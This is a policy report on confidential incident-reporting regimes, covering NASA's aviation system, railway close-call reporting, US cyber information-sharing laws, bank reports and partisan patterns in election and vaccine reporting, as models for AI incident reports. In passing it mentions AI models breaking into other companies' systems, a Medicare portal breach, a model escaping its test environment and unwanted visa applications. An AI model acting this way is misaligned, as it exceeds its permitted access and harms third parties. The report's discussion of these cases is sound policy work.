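William Voss, who headed the Flight Safety Foundation, the magazine's publisher, wanted to abolish the two-year renewals because they made the programmes too easy to disrupt. A manager at American agreed and thought the problems would probably not have arisen without them. Rory Kay, safety chairman of the Air Line Pilots Association, disagreed, arguing that the programmes depend on trust between particular people and that newcomers have to earn it again. An AI reporting agreement on the same two-year cycle would come up for renewal twice in each presidential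 term. That would let a company leave after officials had misused its reports, but it would also give every new administration a chance to end the agreement or demand something for renewing it.

Courts can also order the release of reports filed under the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). In August 2006 a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, and crashed, killing 49 of the 50 people on board. In the lawsuits that followed, a court ordered the release of Comair's ASAP reports. A federal district judge upheld the order, reasoning that Congress could have made such reports confidential but had not. The promises that the airline, the union and the FAA had made to each other did not bind the court. NASA protects reporters better in this respect because it destroys the original reports and so has no names to hand over.

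The Flight Safety Foundation called for a law to protect the reports. It and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. The magazine that published the estimate doesn't explain how it was calculated, and the foundation was then campaigning for the law. Some other reporting systems already have legal protection. In *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, Connell credits a statute that shields hospital safety data from legal discovery with helping the Department of Veterans Affairs and NASA build a similar system for hospitals. Congress has also given some protection to companies' reports of cyber threats.

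### The railways and events the employer already knew about

Railway workers can report to NASA too, through the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) of the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA). The big freight railways stayed out for years. According to Fortune (2023), they considered their internal hotlines sufficient and wanted to keep the right to discipline workers in some cases, while the unions said workers avoided those hotlines for fear of retribution.

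After a Norfolk Southern train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg asked the seven large freight railways on 27 February to join C3RS. Vantuono reported in *AAR* that all of them had agreed by 2 March.

Talks had stalled by August. In a letter that Luczak summarised in *AAR*, the head of the railways' association described the obstacle as the "known event", a rule violation that the railway has already discovered when the worker reports it. The railways offered unlimited protection for events they did not know about, but protection for a known event only once every three years. The unions would accept a limit only on repeats of the same violation, which a worker could report up to three times in three years. A worker caught breaking three different rules three times each could therefore escape discipline nine times in three years under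 the unions' terms, but only once under the railways'.

The railways had a point, because the company learns something new from a report of an event it didn't know about, whereas a worker who reports one it already knows about may only be looking for protection. But the company may not know why the event happened, and a worker who expects discipline has little reason to explain. Vince Verna, a vice-president of the locomotive engineers' union, BLET, dismissed the railways' argument as "old-school, tired rhetoric".

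To support their offer, the railways cited the ASRS, which they said lets airline employees escape discipline once every five years. The FAA's terms don't limit how many reports a pilot may file, and the five-year condition for waiving a penalty counts earlier findings of violation, not earlier reports. In practice, a pilot may well get the waiver only once in five years, because the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty. But the waiver covers only FAA penalties, and the railway workers feared discipline from their employers.

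Norfolk Southern went ahead in January 2024 with a one-year pilot programme, which the FRA said would cover members of two unions in Atlanta, Elkhart in Indiana and Roanoke in Virginia. BLET said that NASA would remove identifying details before a joint committee of the company and the unions reviewed the reports, and that no report would lead to discipline. The other railways were still pressing for a limit like the one they attributed to aviation, according to Fortune (2024). In February 2025, on the second anniversary of the derailment, the unions were still asking all the large freight railways to join fully (Progressive Railroading, *Rail unions call on Class Is to join FRA's close-call reporting system*, 2025).

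Everyone in this dispute accepted NASA as the recipient of the reports. NASA's neutrality could not settle the dispute, because removing identifying details from a report does not protect a worker whose employer already knows their name and violation.

### Money and independence in 2025 and 2026

The ASRS's money trouble began long before its political trouble. Connell said on retiring in 2018 that its funding had been flat since 1997. In March 1996 it received 2,568 reports, according to NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996), and by 2017 the monthly average was three times that. Flat funding may be one reason so few reports get full analysis. The FAA has paid for collecting and analysing the reports, with in-kind help from NASA, so the regulator can weaken the system by limiting its funding, without breaking any promise of confidentiality.

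In June 2025 NASA asked for public comments on the system, and some pilots worried that cuts would follow. Wiles's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports an assurance that the review was routine. Federal law generally requires such a review every three years for programmes that collect information.

NASA itself was under greater pressure. Warwick's *NASA Budget Cuts Focus Aeronautics On Flight Research* reports that the Trump administration's fiscal 2027 budget request again sought a steep cut in aeronautics research, to $609.5 million, after Congress had fully reversed the cuts planned for 2026. In an April 2026 staff report, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accused NASA's leaders of carrying out the president's proposed budget in 2025 instead of the laws Congress had passed. NASA's leaders had denied doing so. The accusation comes from the opposition party and concerns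 the agency as a whole. The ASRS was still receiving thousands of reports a month in early 2026.

Still, these disputes show a limit of the design. NASA is independent of the FAA, but both are executive agencies whose leaders the president appoints. NASA could give pilots the protection they needed from the FAA's enforcement staff. A company that fears the president's own circle would gain much less from reporting to another agency under the same president.

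### What carries over to AI

Several of NASA's practices would suit AI reports. A dated receipt would let a developer prove that it had reported on time if officials later accused it of concealment. Destroying the original reports would reduce the risk that a later administration misuses them. The body that receives AI reports could also copy NASA's advisory committee of industry, union and government representatives, which reviews changes to the reporting system before NASA makes them.

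The anonymity of aviation reports is much harder to copy for AI. Suppose an official wants to identify the pilot behind one of the 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026. If he assumes each report has a different author, and each detail left in the text rules out half of the remaining candidates, he needs about twelve details. To identify one of five frontier AI developers, he needs two or three. A single detail, such as whether the model was writing code or filling in web forms, leaves only two or three companies. An analyst could keep nine details in the pilot's report and still leave about nine candidates, but an AI report edited to protect its source equally well would contain almost nothing an engineer could use.

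Aviation has never found a way to keep aircraft manufacturers anonymous, and their position is similar to that of AI developers. NASA removes the names of pilots and airlines from reports, but it often has to keep the type of aircraft because the fault may lie there. For example, NASA has searched its database at the FAA's request for incidents involving particular warnings on the Boeing 737, and anyone who reads those reports knows who built the aircraft. An AI developer often both builds the model and operates it during the test, so removing the operator's name would not protect the developer if the report still identified the model's builder.

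The exclusions would also cause trouble for AI developers. NASA sends reports of crimes to prosecutors with the name attached, which seldom matters for a pilot who misread a chart. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers, which would ordinarily be a crime if a person did it on purpose. It is unclear how the law should treat a developer whose model did this uninstructed. Under terms like aviation's, a developer might not know before reporting whether the recipient would have to pass its name to the Justice Department. The five-year condition would be just as awkward, since a developer with several incidents a year could lose its safe harbour for five years, longer than a presidential term, after one recorded violation.

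AI reports can also contain instructions for an attack. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, the ASRS received more and more reports about aviation security. Connell writes that they were too sensitive for the usual methods, and NASA proposed a separate system with stronger protections. A report on how a model escaped its test environment might need similar protections, at least until other developers had fixed the same fault. With those protections, fewer outsiders could check what the recipient did with the report.

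The largest difference is that pilots report as individuals, while AI developers report as companies. A pilot can describe an error to NASA without asking the airline, and the waiver protects the pilot personally. A developer's report usually needs approval from managers and lawyers, who weigh its effect on lawsuits, investors and relations with the government. A channel for individual engineers would be closer to the ASRS and would have far more potential reporters. It could hide the engineer's identity but seldom the company's. Like the railway workers, engineers would also have more to fear from their employer than from the regulator.

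## Cybersecurity: breach notices and legal protection for shared information

A judge could order the release of Comair's safety reports because Congress had never made them confidential. In cybersecurity, Congress has passed two laws that protect companies' reports, one for voluntary sharing and one for compulsory reporting. The states had earlier taken a different approach, requiring companies to tell the people whose data they had lost.

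### Breach notices to the people affected

California's legislature passed the first US breach-notification law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A company had to notify a California resident if it knew or reasonably believed that an unauthorised person had acquired the resident's unencrypted personal information. The law defined personal information as a name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number with any code needed to use it. A break-in alone did not trigger the duty, so a company that lost only encrypted files or source code did not have to notify anyone.

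In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint, which had sold personal records to criminals posing as customers, notified about 35,000 Californians. Officials in other states demanded the same for their residents, and the company notified more than 100,000 other people. Other legislatures then copied California's notice law, and in 2018 Alabama became the fiftieth state to have one. Many of these laws still leave part of the decision to the company, which can skip the notices if it concludes that the data is unlikely to be misused.

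In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti measured the effect of state disclosure laws using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws in different years, so the researchers could compare the change in complaints in states where a law had taken effect with the change over the same period in states without one. Their regression accounted for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

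An earlier version of the paper, with data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect, so the result depends somewhat on the years covered. The complaint data may also understate the benefit, because a notice prompts people to check their accounts and complain about thefts they would otherwise have missed. Companies that had to notify Californians also often notified everyone, so people in states without a law received some of the same warnings.

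Breach notices require little trust between a company and the government, because the company notifies its own customers and the law specifies when it must do so. Politics can still affect enforcement. Many states also require companies to notify the attorney general, an elected official in 43 states, who can decide which late notices to pursue.

A similar rule for AI could require a developer to warn the owner of any outside system that its model entered without permission. The owner could often confirm the entry from its own logs. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal, but not a near miss.

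### Voluntary sharing under the 2015 act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a malicious website or a description of a new attack technique, and the defensive measures against them. A company that shares this information, with the government or with other companies, gets several protections under the official text on govinfo, the federal government's document archive:

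- **Liability.** Nobody can sue a private company for sharing or receiving an indicator in the way the act prescribes. To share with the government, a company generally has to use a channel run by the Department of Homeland Security.
- **Antitrust.** Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other against a threat.
- **Public records.** Officials must withhold the information from anyone who requests it under federal or state public-records laws, and have no discretion to release it.
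- **Regulatory use.** No federal, state, tribal or local government may use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. Agencies may draw on it when they write cybersecurity rules.
- **Privilege.** Sharing does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.

Other clauses of the law, published on govinfo, bar officials from making a grant or contract conditional on sharing information. A company that declines to take part incurs no liability. These protections would matter to an AI developer with large government contracts.

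Congress wrote the act two years after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the National Security Agency's surveillance, and the text reflects the distrust that followed. The president may open a second channel at another agency, but not at the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. However, the Homeland Security channel must automatically pass indicators to a list of departments that includes Defense, so the military receives the indicators a company shares even if the company never deals with it directly.

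The act only partly fits AI incidents. *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, notes that the act does not specifically address AI. A report on the software flaw that a model exploited to escape its test environment would probably qualify as an indicator, but an account of why the model tried to escape, or of 20 unwanted visa applications, probably would not.

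### How the protection lapsed

Congress passed the act for a ten-year term, let it expire on 30 September 2025, and has since extended it for less than eight months at a time. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the protections lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. After the first gap, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another. The extension that followed the second gap ran to 30 September 2026, and Congress then moved the expiry date to 11 December in a temporary funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

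No official broke a promise during these gaps. The act's final section, on govinfo, preserves its protections for anything a company shared before an expiry. But the law firm Alston & Bird warned that information a company volunteered after 1 October 2025 might be discoverable in a lawsuit and expose the company to liability.

Hardly anyone in the dispute objects to the protections. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has refused to allow a long renewal of the act unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint concerns past work by CISA, an agency that shares the act's initials. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses him of conflating the agency with the act, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Two of the renewal bills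 would rename the act.

The Trump administration and the Senate sponsors from both parties want a plain extension. The House included a ten-year extension in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked the negotiators in November to keep the ten-year extension. A protection can therefore disappear because a politician wants something in return for it.

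There is little evidence of how the lapse affected sharing. The Congressional Research Service warned that without the act, companies might become less willing to share, and their exchange of information and technical help might collapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. His members had already chosen to share, so they are the companies least likely to stop. Daniel did notice fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to staff and funding cuts.

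Sharing had already collapsed once while the legal protections were fully in force. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators passing through the government's automated feed had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Legal protection may matter more for AI, where companies are less used to sharing. Experts told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that uncertainty about liability is a main reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools.

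### Compulsory reports under the 2022 law

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires companies in sectors such as energy, banking and health care to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. These duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect.

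CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed the statutory deadline of October 2025. In July 2026, the agency was expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). On 23 November, Bureaucracy Times described it as still stuck. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, and companies do so voluntarily.

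The 2022 law gives reports stronger protection in court than the 2015 act does. Under the text on govinfo, nobody may obtain a report, or drafts and other records that a company created solely to prepare it, through discovery or use them as evidence. A plaintiff can still seek the facts of an incident by demanding the company's ordinary logs and emails.

The law also treats companies that report incidents better than those that don't. If CISA suspects an unreported incident, its director can request information from the company, and the answer gets the same protection as a report. If the answer is missing or inadequate after 72 hours, the director can issue a subpoena, according to govinfo. The director may give the subpoenaed information to prosecutors or regulators, who can use it to punish the company. In the reporting model, this raises the penalty for concealment without adding to the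 liability of companies that report. The director, a presidential appointee, could still choose targets for political reasons. CISA must publish the number of subpoenas it issues each year, which would reveal a surge but not who received them.

Under the use limit, regulators generally may not act against a company on information they got solely from its report to CISA. The limit does not apply to a regulator that accepts the same report as fulfilling its own reporting rule. This exception matters to anyone designing a single form for all authorities, because a company that files once to save work may lose the protection from enforcement.

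A second exception, which suits hospitals better than AI developers, lets officials use a report to investigate or prosecute a crime arising from the incident. A hacked hospital wants that investigation, but a developer whose model broke into another company might be the suspect. Prosecutors could not show the report to a jury, but they could use it to decide what to investigate. Both laws also permit use against computer fraud in general. Neither law would do much to reassure a developer that fears a politically motivated prosecution. The task force discussed liability relief in November 2026, but the laws have not yet changed.

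### Public-records requests

An AI incident report that falls outside both laws depends on the general exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act for protection from release. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and one of the main cases on it concerned incident reports. After the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, US utilities set up an institute that collected candid accounts of events at their plants. It gave copies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that the commission not release them. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked for the reports and sued when the commission refused.

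In *Critical Mass* (1992) the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 7–4 for the commission. It held that commercial information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily release it to the public. The campaigners had objected that agencies and industry could agree to label reports voluntary to keep them secret, even where the agency could have demanded them. The court answered that the Freedom of Information Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

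The court kept an older, stricter test for compulsory reports, under which an agency usually had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to get in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much each shop received in food stamp payments. Information now qualifies as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary, so an AI developer would be prudent to get one in writing before sending a report.

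This protects a company from journalists and competitors more than from officials. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that the exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act, a separate criminal law, forbids officials to reveal confidential business information without authority. But the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute, answers to the same president as the official who leaked.

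### Congress and the banks' confidential reports

The Freedom of Information Act states that it does not authorize withholding information from Congress. An older law protects infrastructure information that companies volunteer, and CISA still offers that protection for voluntary incident reports. The portion of that law that PolicyRisk reproduces allows the information to be used in criminal investigations, and another clause expressly allows disclosure to either house of Congress and its committees. The protective sections of the 2015 and 2022 laws neither grant nor deny Congress access. The 2022 law bars any use of a report before an "other authority of the United States". A company could argue that this phrase covers congressional committees, but a committee would probably contest that reading. Members who obtain a report can read it aloud in the chamber, because the Constitution protects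 them from prosecution for what they say there.

Legally protected reports can still reach politicians, as banks' suspicious activity reports show. A US bank must tell the Treasury's financial crimes bureau about transactions it suspects involve crime, generally those of $5,000 or more. The law shields the bank from lawsuits over the report and makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. But Treasury regulations let the secretary give reports to a congressional committee that explains in writing what it wants and why.

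In January 2023 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked the Treasury for reports on the financial dealings of President Biden's son Hunter and other relatives and associates. The Treasury first wanted a fuller explanation, then in March agreed to let the committee read them. Comer accused the administration of stonewalling. The committee also subpoenaed account records directly from banks and published memoranda based on them. Republicans said the evidence showed that foreign money had flowed to the family through a network of companies. In August 2024 three Republican-led committees said the family and its associates had received more than $27 million and concluded that the president had engaged in impeachable conduct.

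Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, said that Comer was recycling debunked claims and that the records showed no wrongdoing by the president. Democrats stressed that a suspicious activity report is an unverified tip that a bank files before anyone has established a crime. The House never voted on articles of impeachment. Republicans and Democrats would disagree about whether the inquiry was accountability or political use of the reports.

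The Treasury had also given reports on Hunter Biden to Republican senators in 2020, when Donald Trump was president. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator, complained that the administration was answering Republican requests quickly while resisting Democratic ones. So each party accused a Treasury run by the other of letting politics decide how readily Congress got the reports. No one had to breach confidentiality in either episode, because the rules left the decision to a political appointee.

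Banks did not visibly stop reporting. They and other financial firms filed about 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2022 and 4.6 million in fiscal 2023. But banks must file, regulators fine them heavily if they don't, and the reports mostly concern customers. An AI developer would be reporting on itself, so the same exposure would probably deter it more. If the recipient destroyed the original reports, as NASA does, a committee would get less from the recipient. The committee could still subpoena the developer's own files, as Comer's committee went to the banks.

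## Election offices and vaccine reports: how party affects what is reported

Banks kept filing suspicious activity reports while the two parties fought over them, because they had to. But election offices can mostly choose what they tell the federal government about attacks on their systems, and patients can choose whether to report a vaccine's side effects. In both cases, people's politics appears to have affected what they reported. Some election officials stopped telling CISA about security problems when they came to distrust the administration running it. During the pandemic, states with a higher share of Republican voters produced more reports of COVID-19 vaccine side effects.

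### How each party came to distrust CISA

States and counties run American elections. In January 2017, after Russia interfered in the 2016 election, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) declared election systems "critical infrastructure", which made them eligible for federal security help. State officials of both parties objected. According to Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026), their national association asked the new Trump administration to withdraw the label, and some officials feared it would lead to federal mandates and reporting requirements.

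CISA, which became DHS's cybersecurity agency in 2018, won over most election officials. Its first director, Chris Krebs, promised that its help would be voluntary and that the states would stay in charge. The agency scanned election offices' networks for weaknesses, ran practice exercises and passed on intelligence about foreign hackers. By late 2018, all 50 states had joined the Elections Infrastructure Information Sharing and Analysis Center (EI-ISAC), a federally funded network for exchanging warnings, run by a nonprofit. Matt Crane, then a Republican county clerk in Colorado, had worried that CISA would go too far. He changed his mind because the agency set clear limits on its role, and he later worked for it as a contractor.

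Many Republicans turned against CISA after the 2020 election. Its director, Chris Krebs, called that election the most secure in US history, which contradicted Donald Trump's false claim to have won it, and Trump fired him that November. Republicans also objected to CISA's work with election officials and social media companies against false information about voting, which they saw as helping to suppress speech. By early 2024, lawmakers' attacks and Republican-led lawsuits had discouraged outside experts from working with the agency, according to Axios' *GOP criticism of top cybersecurity agency could hurt election security* (2024). But Frank LaRose, Ohio's Republican secretary of state, praised CISA's cybersecurity work and called the complaints about misinformation "old news" (AM 920 The Answer's *US cybersecurity agency's future role in elections remains murky*). Republican criticism of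 CISA does not show that Republican election offices hid attacks from it.

Democrats' trust fell sharply in 2025, after Trump returned to office. DHS paused CISA's election security work in February, and the administration's cost-cutting task force fired 130 of the agency's cybersecurity workers. CISA then stopped paying about $10 million a year to EI-ISAC and a sister network for state and local governments. Route Fifty's *Local election officials worry about federal cuts to security, survey shows* (2025) recounts that Trump ordered an investigation of Krebs in April, more than four years after firing him. Krebs was targeted for reporting that he had found no serious problem, so people who receive and assess reports, as well as those who send them, may have reason to fear political retaliation.

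The administration said the changes returned CISA to its proper job. A spokesman told Votebeat that under President Biden the agency had gone beyond its legal authority into "electioneering and censorship". According to CyberScoop, CISA's acting director told Congress in January 2026 that claims of a retreat from election security were "not accurate". Republicans had accused CISA of taking sides in elections, and within about four years Democrats did too.

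Party does not fully explain what election officials share. Local officials across the political spectrum told NPR that they were withholding voter data or security information from the federal government (Parks 2026, *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections*). Crane, who now runs the association of Colorado's county clerks, said he was "actively discouraging" counties from sharing because he did not trust the administration to keep their information confidential. Missouri's Republican secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, expressed "utmost confidence" in Trump and his administration (NOTUS, *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*).

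Companies that make election technology are closer to AI developers, because they would be reporting flaws in their own products. Three of them told Votebeat that they had become less willing to share sensitive information with CISA, but none would say so publicly for fear of reprisal. A later account gives some support to their fear. *Election Officials Fear Trump Has Compromised Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix, 2026) reports that a few months into Trump's second term, political appointees at DHS asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine, hack it and report what it found for the White House. They also told the agency not to alert the manufacturer to any flaws. CISA's staff said they could not do it, partly because the people with the necessary skills had just lost their jobs, and the appointees eventually gave up.

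The account comes from two unnamed former officials, one of whom feared that the White House would save the flaws to discredit an election result it disliked. A flaw is useful for that only until it is fixed, so someone planning to use it this way would want to keep the report from the company best able to fix it.

### The attack on Arizona's candidate portal

On 23 June 2025, two days after the United States bombed Iran, a hacker broke into the website where Arizona candidates file their details. The site let anyone create a profile and upload a photograph. The hacker uploaded code instead, gained access to the server, and replaced candidates' pictures on results pages going back to 2016 with an image of Ayatollah Khomeini. Voter registration and election results were on separate systems, and the Arizona Secretary of State's office found no sign that the hacker had reached them. State officials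 had "moderate confidence" that Iran or its affiliates were responsible, according to Votebeat's *Hackers who breached Arizona election website aimed at other targets, too* (2025).

The Arizona secretary of state's office told the state's homeland security department, the National Guard's cybersecurity team and a security contractor about the attack. The homeland security department then told the FBI. Adrian Fontes, the Democratic secretary of state, decided not to report the attack to CISA straight away.

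Accounts differ over what CISA learned. CyberScoop's *After website hack, Arizona election officials unload on Trump's CISA* reported that the state left the agency out when it contacted federal authorities. Votebeat found that the state department had given CISA some technical details, such as the attacker's internet address, to see whether the agency recognised them, but had not said which office the attacker had hit. A DHS spokesperson said that Arizona had asked for help in late June and that CISA had since given "direct assistance". A year later, *Day Late and a Dollar Short* (2026), by the Arizona Secretary of State's Office, said that the office had made sure DHS was notified but had contained the attack without meaningful help from CISA.

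Most of this is consistent if Fontes's office avoided CISA while the state department approached it without naming the victim. How much CISA helped remains in dispute. Arizona had in effect improvised a way to report through an intermediary without identifying the victim. CISA could check the address against its records, but it couldn't tell from the tip that the attacker was after an election office, so it had no reason to warn other election offices specifically. Arizona learned through the secretaries of state's association that the same attacker had tried other states. The anonymity didn't last long, because Fontes's office announced the intrusion on 1 July.

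Fontes said the administration had "politicized and weakened" CISA. An office might not report to the agency because it fears what a politicised CISA will do with the report, or because it expects little in return from a weakened one. Fontes's chief information security officer, Michael Moore, gave CyberScoop examples of the weakness. Arizona no longer had any federal cybersecurity advisers, and when hackers began exploiting a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software on a Friday that July, CISA's first email to him came on the Monday. Even an office that fully trusted CISA might not have hurried to call it, so the case cannot show that political distrust alone would have kept Arizona silent.

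Staying silent also drew political criticism. Republican leaders in Arizona alleged a cover-up and a break-in to the voter registration database, which the secretary of state's office denied (Kelly (2025), in *Hoffman, Bowyer, Lead Calls for Answers to Cyber Hack Incident*). Arizona Daily Independent's *Complaint Filed Against Secretary of State Fontes* describes a complaint accusing Fontes of breaking federal laws that require reports to DHS and CISA, though the reporting duties in the 2022 law had not yet begun. Fontes also used the attack to seek funding, asking the legislature for $10 million to modernise his systems. His office's 2026 report seeks another $32 million from the federal government.

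In July 2026 Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, offered the states CISA's help again. According to the Arizona Secretary of State's Office, he also demanded that they check their voter rolls against a federal database and threatened their grants if they refused. The office asked how DHS would protect sensitive information from political misuse, and whether states had to meet unrelated demands to get the help. On a call with CISA in August, Fontes told its officials, "I don't trust you" (Votebeat's *Fontes tells Trump’s election security agency*). According to PBS's *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away*, a state official on the call asked why they should trust an agency whose boss wanted to jail them.

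Even so, Arizona planned in late September to accept federal help on Election Day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep*). An office can distrust an agency and still want its help, especially if it doesn't have to hand over much in return. But less help was available than in earlier years. The day before the November election, *The New York Times* reported that CISA would be largely absent, according to Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

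### Surveys of election officials

The Brennan Center for Justice, a left-leaning policy institute, surveys local election officials every year. In spring 2025, 61% of the 858 who answered were concerned about cuts to CISA's services (Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2025* (2025)). Four in five wanted at least as much support from CISA as in 2024 (Axios' *Local election officials start looking to states after Trump cuts* (2025)). By early 2026, 45% of 834 officials were satisfied with federal support, down from 52% in 2024 (Brennan Center's *Local Election Officials Survey 2026* (2026)). Each survey has a margin of error of three points, so the fall is probably real.

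Fear of political interference did not grow over the same period. In 2025, 46% of officials were concerned about politically motivated investigations, compared with 45% in 2026, and the share worried that political leaders would interfere with their work fell from 59% to about half. The surveys therefore support Fontes's complaint about lost help better than his complaint about politics, at least for local officials in general. They are also a weak test of how party affects reporting. Only about one in ten invited officials took part, the main findings do not separate Republicans from Democrats, and officials who worry about an agency may still report incidents to it.

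Membership of EI-ISAC, a measure of what offices do, has fallen to less than 20% of its level before the federal government stopped paying for it, Parks reports. But offices or their states now have to pay to belong, so the fall is weak evidence of lost trust. Paul Lux, a Republican election supervisor in Florida who used to chair the network, told Votebeat that the federal government might do better working through the US Election Assistance Commission, whose commissioners come from both parties. Restoring the money may not be enough. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told senators that some officials thought the damage to their relationship with the federal government might be irreparable (Norden (2026), in *Testimony of Lawrence Norden*).

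### Party and reports of vaccine side effects

Distrust of CISA led some election officials to report less, but distrust of a product can lead people to report more when anyone may report on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) in 1990. It accepts reports from patients, doctors and manufacturers about any health problem that follows a vaccination, without requiring them to show that the vaccine caused it.

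Asch, Luo and Chen (2024), in *Reports of COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events in Predominantly Republican vs Democratic States*, examined 620,456 reports about COVID-19 vaccines given to adults from 2020 to 2022. They did not know how any patient had voted, so they used Trump's share of each state's 2020 vote. They estimated how the rate of reports among vaccinated people, the rate of severe reports, and the proportion of reports that were severe varied with that share. A report counted as severe if the problem caused or threatened death, or led to disability, a hospital stay or an emergency visit. They adjusted for each state's median age, its ratio of men to women and how often its residents reported problems after flu vaccines.

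The table gives the odds ratios for a Trump vote share ten percentage points higher. A ratio of 1.05 means the odds were 5% higher, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

| Age group | Any report | Severe report | Severe share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.21 |
| 18–49 | 1.03 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 50–64 | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 65 and over | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.34 |

Overall, 11% of the reports were severe. Raising the odds that a report was severe by 21% would increase that share to about 13%. Combined with 5% more reports, this would mean roughly 24% more severe reports, close to the 25% in the table. More and less Republican states therefore differed more in how serious the reported problems were than in how many people reported. The state's vote accounted for only about 11% of the variation in overall reporting rates.

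### Real harm, perception or willingness to report

The number of reports depends on how often people fall ill after vaccination, how often they or their doctors suspect the vaccine, and how often they report that suspicion. Any of these could rise with the Republican vote. Asch and colleagues saw no plausible reason why the vaccines would harm people more in Republican states, so they attributed the pattern to perception and willingness to report. They add that it could come from Republicans reporting too much or Democrats reporting too little. The database can't be used to tell which, because it has no neutral group that reports the right amount.

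Their best evidence is the comparison with flu vaccines. The researchers did not find more flu vaccine reports in Republican states, and the share of those reports that were severe fell slightly as the Republican vote rose. If people in Republican states were generally sicker or more inclined to complain, one would expect more reports about flu vaccines there too.

The physician Vinay Prasad, who later ran the FDA's vaccine office, rejected this reasoning in *Unhelpful, inflammatory Jama Network Open paper*. He pointed out that state averages cannot show that Republicans themselves file the extra reports, and argued that researchers could have linked individuals' voting and vaccination records. He also argued that Republicans might actually have more side effects, and that flu vaccines are a poor check because different factors may determine who reacts badly to them. His last objection has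 some support, because the study had only 709 severe flu reports, about 14 per state, which is little data for judging how a state normally reports severe problems.

The differences between age groups are also consistent with real differences in health between states. Among people under 50, the severe share hardly varied with the state's vote, while among those 65 and over it varied a lot. Older people are more likely to have a heart attack or stroke in any given week, vaccinated or not. If older vaccinated people were in worse health in Republican states, more of them would, by coincidence, have gone to hospital soon after a vaccination. Another possible explanation is that older people held stronger views about the vaccines.

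*Perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine side effects by political affiliation* (Farabee and Hawken, 2023) reports an online survey of 1,259 Republicans and Democrats, which avoids the problem of state averages by using individual responses. Among the vaccinated, 21% of Republicans and 25% of Democrats recalled notable side effects, a difference that could be due to chance. Republicans and Democrats who had side effects rated them about equally severe, but only 213 people answered that question, too few to rule out a moderate difference. Yet vaccinated Republicans had 60% lower odds than vaccinated Democrats of recommending the vaccine based on their experience, and Republicans reported side effects among more of their vaccinated friends and relatives than Democrats did.

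Farabee and Hawken's results suggest that people with similar symptoms can draw different conclusions from them depending on their party. This could easily affect reporting, though Farabee and Hawken did not ask whether anyone had filed a report. Attitudes probably explain much of the pattern in VAERS, and real differences in health may explain some of the excess severe reports among older people.

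### How people misread the raw counts

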